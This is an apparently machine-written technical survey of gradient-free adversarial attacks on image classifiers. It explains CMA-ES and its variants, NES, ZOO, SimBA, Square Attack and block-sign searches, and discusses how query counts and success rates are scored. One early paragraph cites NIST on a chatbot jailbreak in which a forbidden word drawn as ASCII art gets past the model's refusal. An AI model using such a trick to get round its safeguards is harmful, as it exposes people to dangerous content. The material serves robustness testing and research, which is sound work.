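# Covariance-adaptive evolution strategies for finding adversarial inputs to neural networks

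## Adversarial inputs and search without gradients

An adversarial input is an input on which a neural network fails, usually a slightly changed version of one that the network handles correctly. Testers look for such inputs to learn where a model fails, and attackers look for them to exploit the failures; most researchers call either search an attack. Covariance-adaptive evolution strategies are one family of methods for finding them. The best known, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), draws candidate changes from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, ranks them by how close each brings the model to failure, and reshapes the distribution along the directions that worked. It needs only the model's outputs. Much simpler methods, which change one fixed coordinate or one square patch at a time, also need only the outputs, and some of them do very well, so it is unclear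 how much the reshaping contributes.

Adversarial inputs predate deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early instances to 1988 and to work on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial inputs by following gradients, which are computed from a model's internals and measure how its output responds to each part of the input.

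In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) start from a photograph that InceptionV3, a widely used image classifier, labels "goose" with 99.9% probability. They add a faint, coarse pattern that changes no colour value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 13 of the usual 255 brightness steps. The classifier's top label is then "park bench", with 18.9% probability.

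For text, NIST describes a chatbot that withholds harmful information when a request contains a forbidden word in plain English, but supplies it when the user draws the word as ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters. The characters change a great deal, but the meaning stays the same. A "slight" change to text has to be slight in meaning, and no known formula measures that as simply as the formulas used for images measure changes in pixel values.

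### The optimisation problem

Let x be the original image, c its correct class, and h(x) the list of scores that the classifier returns, one per class. The tester looks for a changed image x′ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \ \ell(h(x'), c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(x', x) \le \varepsilon .$$

Here φ measures the size of the change, ε is the largest size allowed, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the output is. A common choice, which Roith and colleagues also use, is the margin loss: the best score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct one,

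$$\ell(s, c) = \max_{j \neq c} s_j - s_c .$$

Suppose a classifier gives "goose" 0.60 and "swan", the runner-up, 0.30. The loss is −0.30. A small change that brings the scores to 0.50 and 0.38 raises the loss to −0.12, so the tester knows that the change helped even though the label is still right. Once the loss passes zero, a wrong class is on top and x′ is an adversarial input. (Roith and colleagues print this condition with the inequality reversed, which their own formula contradicts.)

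In an untargeted search any wrong label will do. In a targeted search the tester picks the wrong label t beforehand and maximises the logarithm of its probability, which for raw scores is

$$s_t - \log \sum_j \exp(s_j) .$$

Targeted searches take far more runs of the model than untargeted ones. In Roith and colleagues' experiments on InceptionV3, natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that estimates the gradient from random Gaussian samples, took an average of 1,388 runs for an untargeted success and 10,164 for a targeted one.

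Three ways of measuring the change recur in the experiments:

- **Largest change per pixel value** (the ℓ∞ norm). Every colour value may move, but none by more than ε. The goose fell under a limit of 0.05.
- **Euclidean length** (the ℓ2 norm), the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Roith and colleagues turn an "Egyptian cat" into a "Chesapeake Bay retriever" with a change of length at most 3.
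- **Number of pixels changed** (the ℓ0 norm), with no limit on how far each pixel moves. Two pixels suffice in one of their pictures to turn "cup" into "consommé". That is a mild mistake, since consommé comes in cups, but it counts as a full success.

These limits permit quite different changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values. If every value moves by 0.05, the Euclidean length of the change is about 19. A change of length 3 moves each value by less than 0.008 if it is spread evenly, but it could instead move nine values across the whole range from 0 to 1. A success rate under one limit is therefore a poor guide to the rate under another.

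A random search will also keep proposing changes that break the limit. The tester can pull each proposal back to the nearest permitted image just before running the model, but many different proposals then become the same image with the same loss, so comparing them gives the search no direction. Alternatively, the tester can write every change as ε·tanh(w), which stays within ±ε for any number w. When Roith and colleagues ran a simplified CMA-ES on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, it averaged 984 queries when proposals were pulled back and 840 with the tanh formula. This choice alone made a difference of about 15%, so it could help explain why two papers report different figures for what looks like the same method.

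### What the tester can observe

With full access to the model (the white-box setting), the tester can compute the gradient of the loss and so learn in one step which way to change every pixel. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) compares attacks with and without gradients on InceptionV3, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 0.05. A standard gradient method fooled the network on 99.9% of images in 20 steps. NES, without gradients, fooled it on 80.3% and averaged 1,660 queries per successful attack.

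Black-box search uses only outputs, and it matters a great deal which outputs. In the score-based setting the model returns a score for each class, so the tester can compute the margin loss and watch it rise. In the label-only setting, which many papers call decision-based, the model returns the winning class and nothing else. Nearly all small changes then produce the same answer as no change, and there is no slope to climb. Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, accordingly pose the problem the other way round. They ask for the smallest change that alters the label:

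$$\min_{x'} \ \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_j h_j(x') \neq c .$$

Once the tester has any misclassified image, however distorted, the length of the change gives the search something graded to reduce.

A query is one run of the model on one input. A method that draws 23 candidates per round, as Duwe and colleagues mostly do, ordinarily uses 23 queries per round. The query budget caps the total, partly to limit cost. Duwe and colleagues add that a company may notice heavy use of its model and cut off access.

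### Failing points and failure regions

The altered goose is a single failing point, and the pictures around it may or may not fail too. A failure region is a connected set of inputs, or of parameters that generate inputs, on which the model fails. Software testers have worked with the idea for decades. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes such a region by its size, as a share of all possible inputs, and by its shape, which may be a block, a strip or a scatter of points. Earlier studies it cites found that failing inputs tend to cluster, forming blocks and strips more often than isolated points.

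Some evidence suggests that neural networks behave similarly. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Pfister and colleagues trained networks on simple artificial data and plotted the area around the failures they found. The failures lay in one contiguous region beside the true boundary between the classes. Photographs are much messier than this data, so the result shows that such regions can exist, but not how common they are.

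Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, searched for adversarial regions in the space of camera angles. They rendered a teapot from all sides and found that a small turn of the camera dropped InceptionV3's confidence from 100% to almost nothing. They define an adversarial region as a box of angles around a starting point where the correct class has a low average score. Because only the average must be low, the box may still contain views that the network classifies correctly.

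A search for a single failing input can stop once it finds one, but finding the region of failures around that input takes more searching. Huang and colleagues start at a failing input and step away from it in a chosen direction. They continue while the new inputs fail. When one passes, they turn back and halve the step, repeating this until they are close to the region's boundary. They then do the same in other directions. With d variables there are 2d directions along the axes and, optionally, 2^d along the diagonals, for a total of 8 with two variables and 1,044 with ten. For an image with 150,528 values, the axes alone would require 301,056 searches of several queries each. Describing a region is therefore realistic mainly when a handful of parameters, such as camera position and lighting, generate the input.

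In their work on autonomous systems such as driverless cars, Lee, Kochenderfer and their co-authors treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. A single failing point completes the first task but gives very little information about the probability of failure.

### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed list of typically tens of thousands of entries or more. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one such as "unforgettable" might become "un", "forget" and "table". Each token has a number that serves only as a label, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 need not be similar. The model uses a table to replace each token with an embedding, a vector of often thousands of real numbers learned in training. All further computation runs on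 these vectors. The embeddings have some geometric structure, in that tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have embeddings near one another.

Unlike a slightly changed pixel, which is still a valid pixel, a slightly changed token embedding almost always lies between tokens and corresponds to no text. A tester who can only send text to a model cannot submit such a vector. The search must therefore either run over the tokens themselves or run over vectors and round each one to a nearby token. With rounding, a small move may lead back to the token it started from. Trying every combination is infeasible, since twenty positions and a list of 50,000 tokens allow about 10^94 of them. The changed text may also have to keep its meaning. NIST names this requirement and the discreteness of text as the main difficulties of the field.

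### How to score a search

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares methods by how often they succeed, how many queries they use and how large a change they make. It tests only images that the network initially classifies correctly, since a misclassified image would count as a success before the search began. Label-only searches try to reduce the size of the change, so *CGBA* (2023) reports the median Euclidean length of the change reached within a given number of queries. It also reports the area under the curve of that length against queries, which is small when a method finds small changes in few queries.

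Two published success rates for the same network, say 92.2% and 100%, may not be comparable, because papers define success differently. *Back in Black* (2021) finds that some papers count a wrong label as a success, while others also require the attack to produce it within a fixed number of queries.

Query counts have a worse problem, because they are commonly averaged over successful runs only, which can make a better attack look less efficient. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark suite for black-box attacks, computes both the mean and the median this way. Suppose two methods each attack ten images with a budget of 1,000 queries per image. Method A solves four easy images in 100 queries each and fails on the other six. Method B solves the same four in 50 queries each, solves four harder ones in 900 each, and fails on two. Method B's mean and median are both 475 queries, compared with 100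 for Method A, even though Method B solves twice as many images and needs half as many queries on the images that both solve.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Images solved | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Mean queries, successful runs | 100 | 475 |
| Median queries, successful runs | 100 | 475 |
| Mean queries, the four images both solve | 100 | 50 |
| Mean queries, all runs, failures counted as 1,000 | 640 | 580 |
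| All queries divided by number of successes | 1,600 | 725 |

B is at least as good as A on every image, and twice as fast on the images both solve. But B's mean over successes is almost five times as high as A's, because it includes the hard images that only B solves.

Roith and colleagues tested several methods that could change a single pixel, with a budget of 10,000 queries. A simple search that keeps one candidate and replaces it whenever a random change improves on it succeeded on 4.3% of images, with a mean of 31.8 queries in successful runs. Consensus-based optimisation, an existing method that moves a population of candidates toward a weighted average, succeeded on 7.5%, with a mean of 1,131.2 queries in successful runs. Over all runs, however, the population method had the lower mean, at 9,325 queries compared with 9,571 for the simple search.

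Moon and colleagues correct for the bias by averaging only over images that the weakest method also solved. In one of their comparisons, this lowers the mean for the Bandits method from 1,877 queries to 520. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the hard images, where a better method may have its main advantage. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) keeps all the images and counts each failure as using the full budget. This understates the number of queries needed, because a failed run would have needed an unknown number beyond the budget. When fewer than half the runs succeed, the median equals the budget.

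*COCO*, a platform for comparing optimisation methods (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), divides all queries, including those from failed runs, by the number of successes. This estimates how many queries a method would use if it were restarted until it succeeded. For the one-pixel results, it gives roughly 223,000 queries per success for the simple search and 124,000 for the population method. The estimate assumes that the runs are repetitions of similar problems, but different images are not similar problems. If no single pixel can change an image's label, restarting the search on that image will not help.

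Hansen and colleagues also plot the share of problems solved against the number of queries spent, counting failed runs in the total. In the ten-image example, B's curve reaches 40% at 50 queries and A's reaches it at 100. The two curves are then level until 900 queries, when B's rises to 80%.

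## How covariance matrix adaptation works

All evolution strategies move their sampling toward the candidates that did best. CMA-ES, which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed in papers published in 1996 and 2001, also learns how the variables depend on one another, which the first evolution strategies of the 1960s and 1970s did not. If candidates that change two variables together keep doing well, later batches contain more such candidates.

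*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the standard version, which minimises a function f of n real variables. In an attack on a classifier, f can be the margin loss with its sign reversed, and n is the number of values that the search may change. The distribution of candidates is defined by its mean m, the step size σ, which sets its overall scale, and the n × n covariance matrix C, which sets its shape. The diagonal entries of C are the variances of the individual variables, and the other entries show which variables tend to change together. C starts as the identity matrix, so the candidates are initially spread equally in every direction around the mean.

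### One generation

A generation begins with λ random candidates:

$$x_k = m + \sigma\, y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, \lambda .$$

The program factorises C as BD²Bᵀ, where D holds the stretching factors and B the rotation. To draw each y, it takes n independent standard normal numbers, stretches them along the axes by D and then rotates the result by B. The default batch size, 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, grows slowly with n, from 6 for two variables to 39 for the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image.

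The tester runs the model on all λ candidates and sorts them by f, so that x₁:λ is the best, x₂:λ the second best, and so on. The mean then moves toward the best μ of them, usually half the batch:

$$m' = m + c_m \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\,(x_{i:\lambda} - m) .$$

The weights w are positive, decrease with rank and add up to 1. The learning rate c_m is normally 1, so the new mean is the weighted average of the selected candidates. In a batch of six, the default weights for the best three are 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. The quantity μ_eff = 1/Σwᵢ², about 2 in this example, is the number of equally weighted candidates that would average out as much noise.

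Next, the algorithm updates two evolution paths, which are fading sums of the mean's recent steps:

$$p_c' = (1-c_c)\,p_c + \sqrt{c_c(2-c_c)\,\mu_{\text{eff}}}\;\frac{m'-m}{\sigma}$$

$$p_\sigma' = (1-c_\sigma)\,p_\sigma + \sqrt{c_\sigma(2-c_\sigma)\,\mu_{\text{eff}}}\;C^{-1/2}\,\frac{m'-m}{\sigma}$$

Both start at zero. Each generation shrinks the old path slightly and adds the newest step, and the rates c_c and c_σ determine how fast old steps fade. The square roots keep the paths on a standard scale, so that under purely random rankings p_c would eventually have the same distribution as a single y. The factor C^(−1/2) in the second path undoes the stretching of the cloud, so the expected length of p_σ does not depend on its direction. (The full algorithm also stops adding steps to p_c while p_σ is unusually long, a sign that the step size is far too small. Otherwise C would stretch too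 quickly.)

The first path feeds into the covariance:

$$C' = (1-c_1-c_\mu)\,C + c_1\,p_c'\,p_c'^{\mathsf T} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}\, y_{i:\lambda}^{\mathsf T} .$$

The update scales the old matrix down slightly and adds two new terms to compensate. For any vector y, adding the matrix yyᵀ to C stretches the cloud of candidates along y, which makes similar steps more likely in the next batch. The middle term, the rank-one update, uses the evolution path as y. The last term, the rank-mu update, uses the step of each selected candidate.

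The path is useful because yyᵀ is the same for y and −y, so the rank-mu update can be the same whether the mean moves steadily in one direction or jumps back and forth along a line. The path adds up the signed steps first, so steady progress makes it long and jumping back and forth keeps it short. Hansen reports that on functions with one long axis to learn, the path reduces the number of evaluations needed to the order of n, even though c₁ is only about 2/n². The other rate, c_μ, is about μ_eff/n². Both rates have to be small because one small batch gives a very poor estimate of an n-by-n matrix. C therefore changes slowly when n is large.

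Since 2016, Hansen's default has also given negative weights to the worse half of the batch in the covariance update, which removes variance along directions that did badly. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) describes a software framework in which each part of the algorithm is replaceable and negative weights are an option, off by default.

The second path sets the step size:

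$$\sigma' = \sigma \exp\!\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\lVert p_\sigma' \rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathcal{N}(0,I)\rVert} - 1\right)\right)$$

The denominator is the path's average length if the rankings were random, roughly √n. A longer path means that recent steps pointed the same way and that fewer, larger steps could have covered the same distance, so σ rises. If the path is shorter, the steps have been cancelling each other out, so σ falls. The damping constant d_σ, usually a little above 1, limits how fast σ can change.

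The covariance could in principle handle scale as well, since doubling σ has the same effect as multiplying C by four. But its learning rates are too low to change the scale quickly enough. According to Hansen, a good strategy on a simple, round bowl-shaped function has to shrink its steps by a factor of about 1.28 every n evaluations.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Let the mean be (0, 0), the step size 1 and the covariance the identity matrix. The search draws four candidates and keeps the best two, (1, −1) and (2, −1), with equal weights. With c_m = 1, the new mean is their average, (1.5, −1).

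For the covariance, take c_μ = 0.3 and leave out the rank-one term. The two selected steps contribute

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&-1.5\\-1.5&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the new covariance is

$$0.7\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+0.3\begin{pmatrix}2.5&-1.5\\-1.5&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.45&-0.45\\-0.45&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

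The round cloud has become an ellipse. Its standard deviation is 1.31 along the long axis and 0.85 along the short one, and the long axis slopes down to the right at about 32 degrees, close to the 34 degrees at which the mean moved. The negative off-diagonal entry means that when the first variable goes up, the second now tends to go down. Before any change in σ, the probability density of the step (1.5, −1) is about 1.8 times what it was, and that of its mirror image (1.5, 1) is about 0.6 times what it was. The density of the reverse step, (−1.5, 1), has also risen by a factor of 1.8, because the rank-mu update ignores sign. (A rate of 0.3 makes the effect easy to see. Hansen's default for this case is about 0.06.)

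The formula measures the selected steps from the old mean. Some older algorithms instead measure the spread of the selected candidates around their own average. Here the deviations would be (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), and the same rate of 0.3 would give variances of 0.775 and 0.7. The cloud would shrink along both axes just when the search had found a good direction. Hansen shows that on a steady slope this variant keeps losing variance in the downhill direction, so it can stall long before it reaches a minimum.

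With Hansen's default constants for two equally weighted candidates, c_σ is 0.44 and d_σ is 1.44. The path p_σ becomes (1.76, −1.18). Its length is 2.12, compared with an average of 1.25 under random ranking, so the step size rises from 1 to about 1.24. The next batch is drawn from a distribution with a shifted mean, a tilted shape and a larger spread.

### Rankings and rotations

CMA-ES uses the values of f only to sort the candidates, so replacing f by 10f, f³ or any other strictly increasing function of f leaves the run unchanged, given the same random numbers. In a targeted attack, the tester can supply either the target class's probability or its logarithm, and CMA-ES will propose the same images. Ordinary gradient descent lacks this property. Bensadon (2013) points out in *Black-box optimization using geodesics in statistical manifolds* that descent on the average of f moves ten times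 as fast if f is multiplied by ten.

Ranking also keeps one extreme score from dominating an update. But it ignores how much better one candidate is than another, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. Ties are a bigger problem. If all candidates have the same value, their order is arbitrary, and according to Hansen's analysis the mean, the covariance and the logarithm of the step size then have no tendency to move in any particular direction. A tester who sees only labels, and uses "right" or "wrong" as f, will get ties for nearly all small changes. Hansen advises stopping and reformulating f when the search reaches such a flat stretch.

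CMA-ES is invariant to rotations of the input space. Rotating the space in which f is defined, along with the starting point, rotates the candidates in the same way and leaves performance unchanged. The performance of a method that changes one variable at a time depends on the axes used to write the input, so it can be fast with one set of axes and slow with another.

A strategy can be rotation-invariant without learning a covariance matrix. One that always samples from a round Gaussian is rotation-invariant, since a rotated sphere is still a sphere, but it can be equally slow in every orientation. Learning C lets the search adapt to a badly scaled problem in any orientation. Hansen adds that performance becomes uniform across stretched versions of a problem only after C has adapted, and a short run may end before then.

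Attack problems also favour certain axes. A limit on how much each pixel value can change confines the search to a cube whose sides line up with the pixel axes. A method that treats all directions alike may therefore ignore useful information.

### The covariance and the curvature

The theory of CMA-ES is clearest for convex quadratic functions,

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\, x^{\mathsf T} H x ,$$

where H is a positive definite matrix. The graph of such a function is a bowl with one minimum and elliptical contours. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction.

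If H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, then f = 50x₁² + ½x₂². This bowl is much steeper along x₁ than along x₂, and steps short enough for x₁ are about ten times too short for x₂. If C is the inverse of H, with diagonal entries 0.01 and 1, the candidates have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the steep direction and 1 in the shallow one. In general, substituting x = H^(−1/2)z turns f into ½zᵀz, a round bowl on which round sampling works well. C only has to match the inverse Hessian up to a constant factor, because σ sets the overall scale. If the bowl lies at an angle to the axes, the inverse Hessian has off-diagonal entries, so C must have them too.

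Hansen wrote in 2016 that experiments strongly supported the claim that C approaches the shape of the inverse Hessian, but that nobody had a rigorous proof. *Mirror Natural Evolution Strategies* (2019) still described it as a conjecture. Shir and Yehudayoff proved a related result for round sampling in *On the covariance-Hessian relation in evolution strategies*. If the best of λ candidates is selected in each of many draws, the covariance of these winners becomes proportional to the inverse Hessian as λ grows. Rankings alone can therefore provide information about curvature. The theorem does not cover CMA-ES, which uses small batches from a distribution that keeps changing.

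Other proofs concern speed. A method converges linearly if its distance to the minimum shrinks by a constant factor per generation in the long run. A strategy with fixed round sampling converges more slowly as the bowl becomes more elongated. *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) proved that a relative of CMA-ES converges linearly on every convex quadratic function, at a rate that does not depend on the elongation. According to *A Superlinearly Convergent Evolution Strategy* (2025), this relative was the first evolution strategy with a thorough proof that covariance adaptation helps. But it updates its matrix by a different rule than CMA-ES, so the result does not carry over to CMA-ES.

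CMA-ES is harder to analyse than a strategy with fixed round sampling because the covariance can also adapt badly. With fixed round sampling, a given bowl has a fixed elongation. A changing C can make the bowl arbitrarily elongated relative to the sampling distribution, and a proof has to show that this does not keep happening. Researchers succeeded by dividing out the step size and the overall size of C and studying what remains. *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES* (2024) showed that, if zooming in on the minimum leaves all rankings unchanged, these rescaled quantities form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Gissler (2026), in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima*, cites his own 2024 proof that CMA-ES converges linearly on ellipsoidal functions.

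Functions with this zooming property cannot have several separate minima. Gissler's 2026 theorem covers functions that do, and proves that a strategy converges linearly to a smooth local minimum with high probability if it starts close enough to that minimum with a small enough step size. The strategy adapts only its mean and step size, and Gissler leaves the extension to covariance adaptation for future work.

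Attacks on classifiers fit this theory poorly. An untargeted attack can stop as soon as a wrong class scores highest, which may happen on a slope far from any minimum. Under the tanh formula, which keeps every pixel change within its limit, there may be no minimum at a finite point. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, observe that the best changes tend to lie at or near the limit, which tanh reaches only at infinity. They conclude that fast step-size growth matters in this setting. On a long slope, the covariance can stretch toward the downhill direction, as in the two-dimensional example. This may help a great deal, but the inverse-Hessian results do not show that it will.

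### Relatives and their costs

Attack experiments use several related methods that differ from CMA-ES in more than the covariance. In the table, O(n) means growth in proportion to n. The last column gives the memory needed to store the shape of the distribution for a 224-by-224 colour image, at eight bytes per number.

| Method | What it adapts | What it uses | Time per candidate | Memory for shape |
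|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1) strategy | Mean, step size | Better or worse | O(n) | None |
| NES with fixed covariance | Mean | Values of f | O(n) | None |
| CMA-ES with C fixed | Mean, step size | Ranking | O(n) | None |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | Mean, step size, n variances | Ranking | O(n) | 1.2 MB |
| Limited-memory CMA-ES, m vector pairs | Mean, step size, up to m directions | Ranking | O(mn) | 72 MB for m = 30 |
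| Full CMA-ES | Mean, step size, all of C | Ranking | O(n²) | 181 GB |

The simplest strategy, the (1+1), keeps one point, draws one new candidate around it and moves there if the candidate is better. The usual one-fifth rule increases the step size when more than a fifth of recent candidates succeed and decreases it when fewer do. Meunier and colleagues also run it with a Cauchy distribution in place of the Gaussian. This produces occasional very large changes in single variables, which helps when the variables act more or less independently. The (1+1) strategy does not adapt a covariance matrix, unlike the similarly named (1+1)-CMA-ES.

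NES is a more confusing name. In its general form, the natural evolution strategy improves the average value of a function F under a distribution by following the natural gradient, a version of the gradient that does not depend on how one writes down the distribution's parameters. Most attacks use a much reduced form. As Roith and colleagues write it, the covariance stays round and fixed, and only the mean moves:

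$$m' = m + \frac{\eta\,\sigma}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} F(m+\sigma\xi_k)\,\xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here the search maximises F, and η is the learning rate. The update weights each random direction ξ by the value of F at the point it leads to. Any constant part of F cancels on average, because ξ and −ξ are equally likely. For small σ, the remainder is approximately a multiple of the gradient of F. Attack programs commonly pass this estimate to an ordinary gradient method.

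Other members of the NES family do learn a full covariance. One of them, xNES, is close to CMA-ES without the evolution paths, and Bensadon shows that both xNES and a version of CMA-ES with only the rank-mu update follow from the same natural-gradient framework. When an attack paper reports that CMA-ES beats "NES", the two methods differ in at least three ways: CMA-ES learns a full covariance, uses rankings instead of values, and adapts its step size instead of keeping σ fixed.

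A better test is to run CMA-ES with C fixed at the identity and everything else unchanged. De Nobel and colleagues include this version in a comparison on 24 standard test functions with up to 40 variables. It did well on two functions. On some functions with many local minima, it seemed to do as well as the versions that adapt a matrix, so adapting the covariance can be unnecessary even on problems designed to be hard.

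Diagonal CMA-ES, or separable CMA-ES, keeps one variance per variable and sets all other entries of C to zero. In the two-dimensional example it would keep 1.45 and 1 and drop the −0.45, so the cloud would widen but not tilt. This reduces the number of quantities to learn from n(n+1)/2 to n, or from about 11.3 billion to 150,528 for the colour image. Loshchilov (2014), in *A Computationally Efficient Limited Memory CMA-ES for Large Scale Optimization*, notes that the method loses rotation invariance in exchange. De Nobel and colleagues show that it does well on an elongated bowl that lines up with the axes and poorly when the same bowl is rotated.

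Loshchilov also reports, however, that the diagonal method outperformed full CMA-ES on the Rosenbrock function with more than 100 variables, even though the function is a curved valley in which the variables interact. Having far fewer quantities to learn may have made up for ignoring correlations.

Limited-memory versions keep some correlations without ever storing an n-by-n matrix. Loshchilov's method saves m pairs of vectors, each made of an evolution path p and a companion vector v. To draw a candidate, it starts with a round random vector z, sets x = z, and then applies the saved pairs one after another:

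$$x \leftarrow a\,x + b_j\,(v_j \cdot z)\,p_j .$$

Each pair stretches the result along one remembered direction. Successive paths are nearly identical, so the program tries to keep pairs from generations that are some distance apart. Loshchilov finds that 20 or 30 directions can be enough for problems with more than 1,000 variables. An improved version in *LM-CMA* (Loshchilov, 2015) outperforms full CMA-ES on elongated problems with interacting variables, and its advantage grows with n. Other models need less computation. One learns a single long direction, and another combines a single direction with a separate scale for each variable.

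Full CMA-ES stores and factorises C. The factorisation takes time of order n³, but the program does this only once every several generations, so the average is of order n² per candidate. Two variants, Cholesky-CMA-ES and MA-ES, update a factor of C directly. They run faster and needed no more evaluations on most of the functions de Nobel and colleagues tested, but they still store n² numbers.

For a few hundred variables, this computation is usually minor compared with running a large neural network. For a whole image it is prohibitive, so Meunier and colleagues use the diagonal version. They also reduce n by giving all the pixels in a square tile the same change. If the tester changes a 224-by-224 colour image in tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, only 588 variables remain, and the full covariance matrix takes up less than 3 MB.

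## Fixed coordinate-wise search and the choice of axes

Several strong attacks learn no covariance. They try moves from a list fixed in advance, such as raising one pixel value or recolouring one block of pixels, and keep the moves that help. How well this works depends on whether the moves suit the function, and the choice of moves can matter a lot even for a function of two variables.

### One pixel value at a time

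Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, measure the gradient that a black-box model does not reveal. They raise one pixel value by h = 0.0001, lower it by the same amount, and compare the results:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h\,u_i) - f(x - h\,u_i)}{2h},$$

where uᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Their f adds the squared length of the change to a loss, so lowering it brings the image closer to a wrong label while keeping the change small.

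Measuring each slope takes two queries. In this experiment InceptionV3 accepts images of 299 by 299 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 268,203 values in total, so a full gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO instead picks 128 values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, changes those values and picks again.

Combined with the value of f(x), the same queries also give the curvature along each coordinate. One variant of ZOO divides the slope by the curvature, as in Newton's method. Another uses Adam, a standard rule for training networks, which scales each coordinate's steps by running averages of its past slopes. Adam was faster. Both rules give every pixel value its own step length, much as diagonal CMA-ES gives each its own variance, but neither records how pixel values interact.

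For large images, Chen and colleagues first search over a 32-by-32-pixel pattern of changes and enlarge it to full size. When progress slows, they switch to a 64-by-64 pattern and pick pixels more often from the regions where the changes have been largest so far. ZOO adapts its step size and the regions it samples, but its axes stay fixed within each pattern.

### Trial steps without slopes

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* describes SimBA, which changes an image step by step without measuring slopes. SimBA picks a vector q at random from a list of orthonormal vectors, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. It adds e·q to the image, where e is a fixed step size, and keeps the step if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting e·q, and if that fails too, it leaves the image unchanged. It never uses the same vector twice. An update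 takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. In the simplest list, the pixel basis, each vector changes one colour value of one pixel.

Because the vectors are orthonormal, the size of the total change is easy to work out. After T accepted steps the change is

$$\delta = e\,(\pm q_1 \pm q_2 \pm \dots \pm q_T).$$

In the squared length, every product of two different vectors is zero and every product of a vector with itself is 1, so

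$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 = e^2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert q_t \rVert_2^2 = T e^2, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = e\sqrt{T}.$$

Clipping colour values to the valid range can only shorten the change, so its length after T accepted steps of size e is at most e√T. With the paper's step size of 0.2, this limit is 3 after 225 accepted steps. If all 225 steps pointed in the same direction, the limit would be 45.

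A smaller step size e makes the final change to the input less visible but requires more queries. In the paper's measurements, the average fall in probability is nearly proportional to the step size. If that holds throughout a run, halving e doubles the number of steps needed and makes the final change shorter by a factor of √2.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) points out a drawback of using each vector only once. All later steps are at right angles to an early step, so they cannot undo it if it turns out to be a mistake.

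### Blocks and patches

When an attack may change each pixel value by at most ε, it makes sense to consider only changes of +ε and −ε. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the best permitted change would move every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss's slope for that value. Moon and colleagues found that a gradient attack run to convergence also puts most values at these extremes. Their "parsimonious" attack therefore searches only over signs.

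The attack also gives all the pixels in a block the same sign. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it begins with blocks 32 pixels wide on a 256-by-256 grid, separately for each of three colours. That makes 192 signs, all initially negative. The program tests how much flipping each block to +ε would raise the loss, and flips the block that would raise it most. It continues until no flip raises the loss, then checks whether flipping any block back would. Next it splits every block into four and repeats these steps. Most attacks end well before the blocks become very small.

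Each flip can change what the remaining flips would gain, so a strict version would have to retest them all after every flip. To save queries, the program retests only the block with the largest recorded gain, and flips it if its new gain still exceeds the recorded gains of the other blocks. This shortcut still picks the best block if gains can only shrink as more blocks flip, a property called submodularity.

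Moon and colleagues show with a two-pixel example that submodularity can fail. Let the loss be log(1 + exp(x₁ + x₂)), with each pixel at −1 or 1. Changing the second pixel from −1 to 1 raises the loss by 0.57 if the first pixel is −1, but by 1.43 if the first pixel is 1. An increase measured before the first pixel changes to 1 therefore understates the increase available afterward. On CIFAR-10, the greedy method still reached losses comparable to those of a gradient attack.

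Square Attack is a random search with moves of a fixed form. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each randomly perturbed by +ε or −ε in every colour channel. It then repeatedly picks a random square, sets the perturbation in each colour channel there to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares can lie anywhere and overlap, so they do not form a set of axes, and the search is not strictly coordinate-wise. The overlap also allows later squares to undo earlier mistakes.

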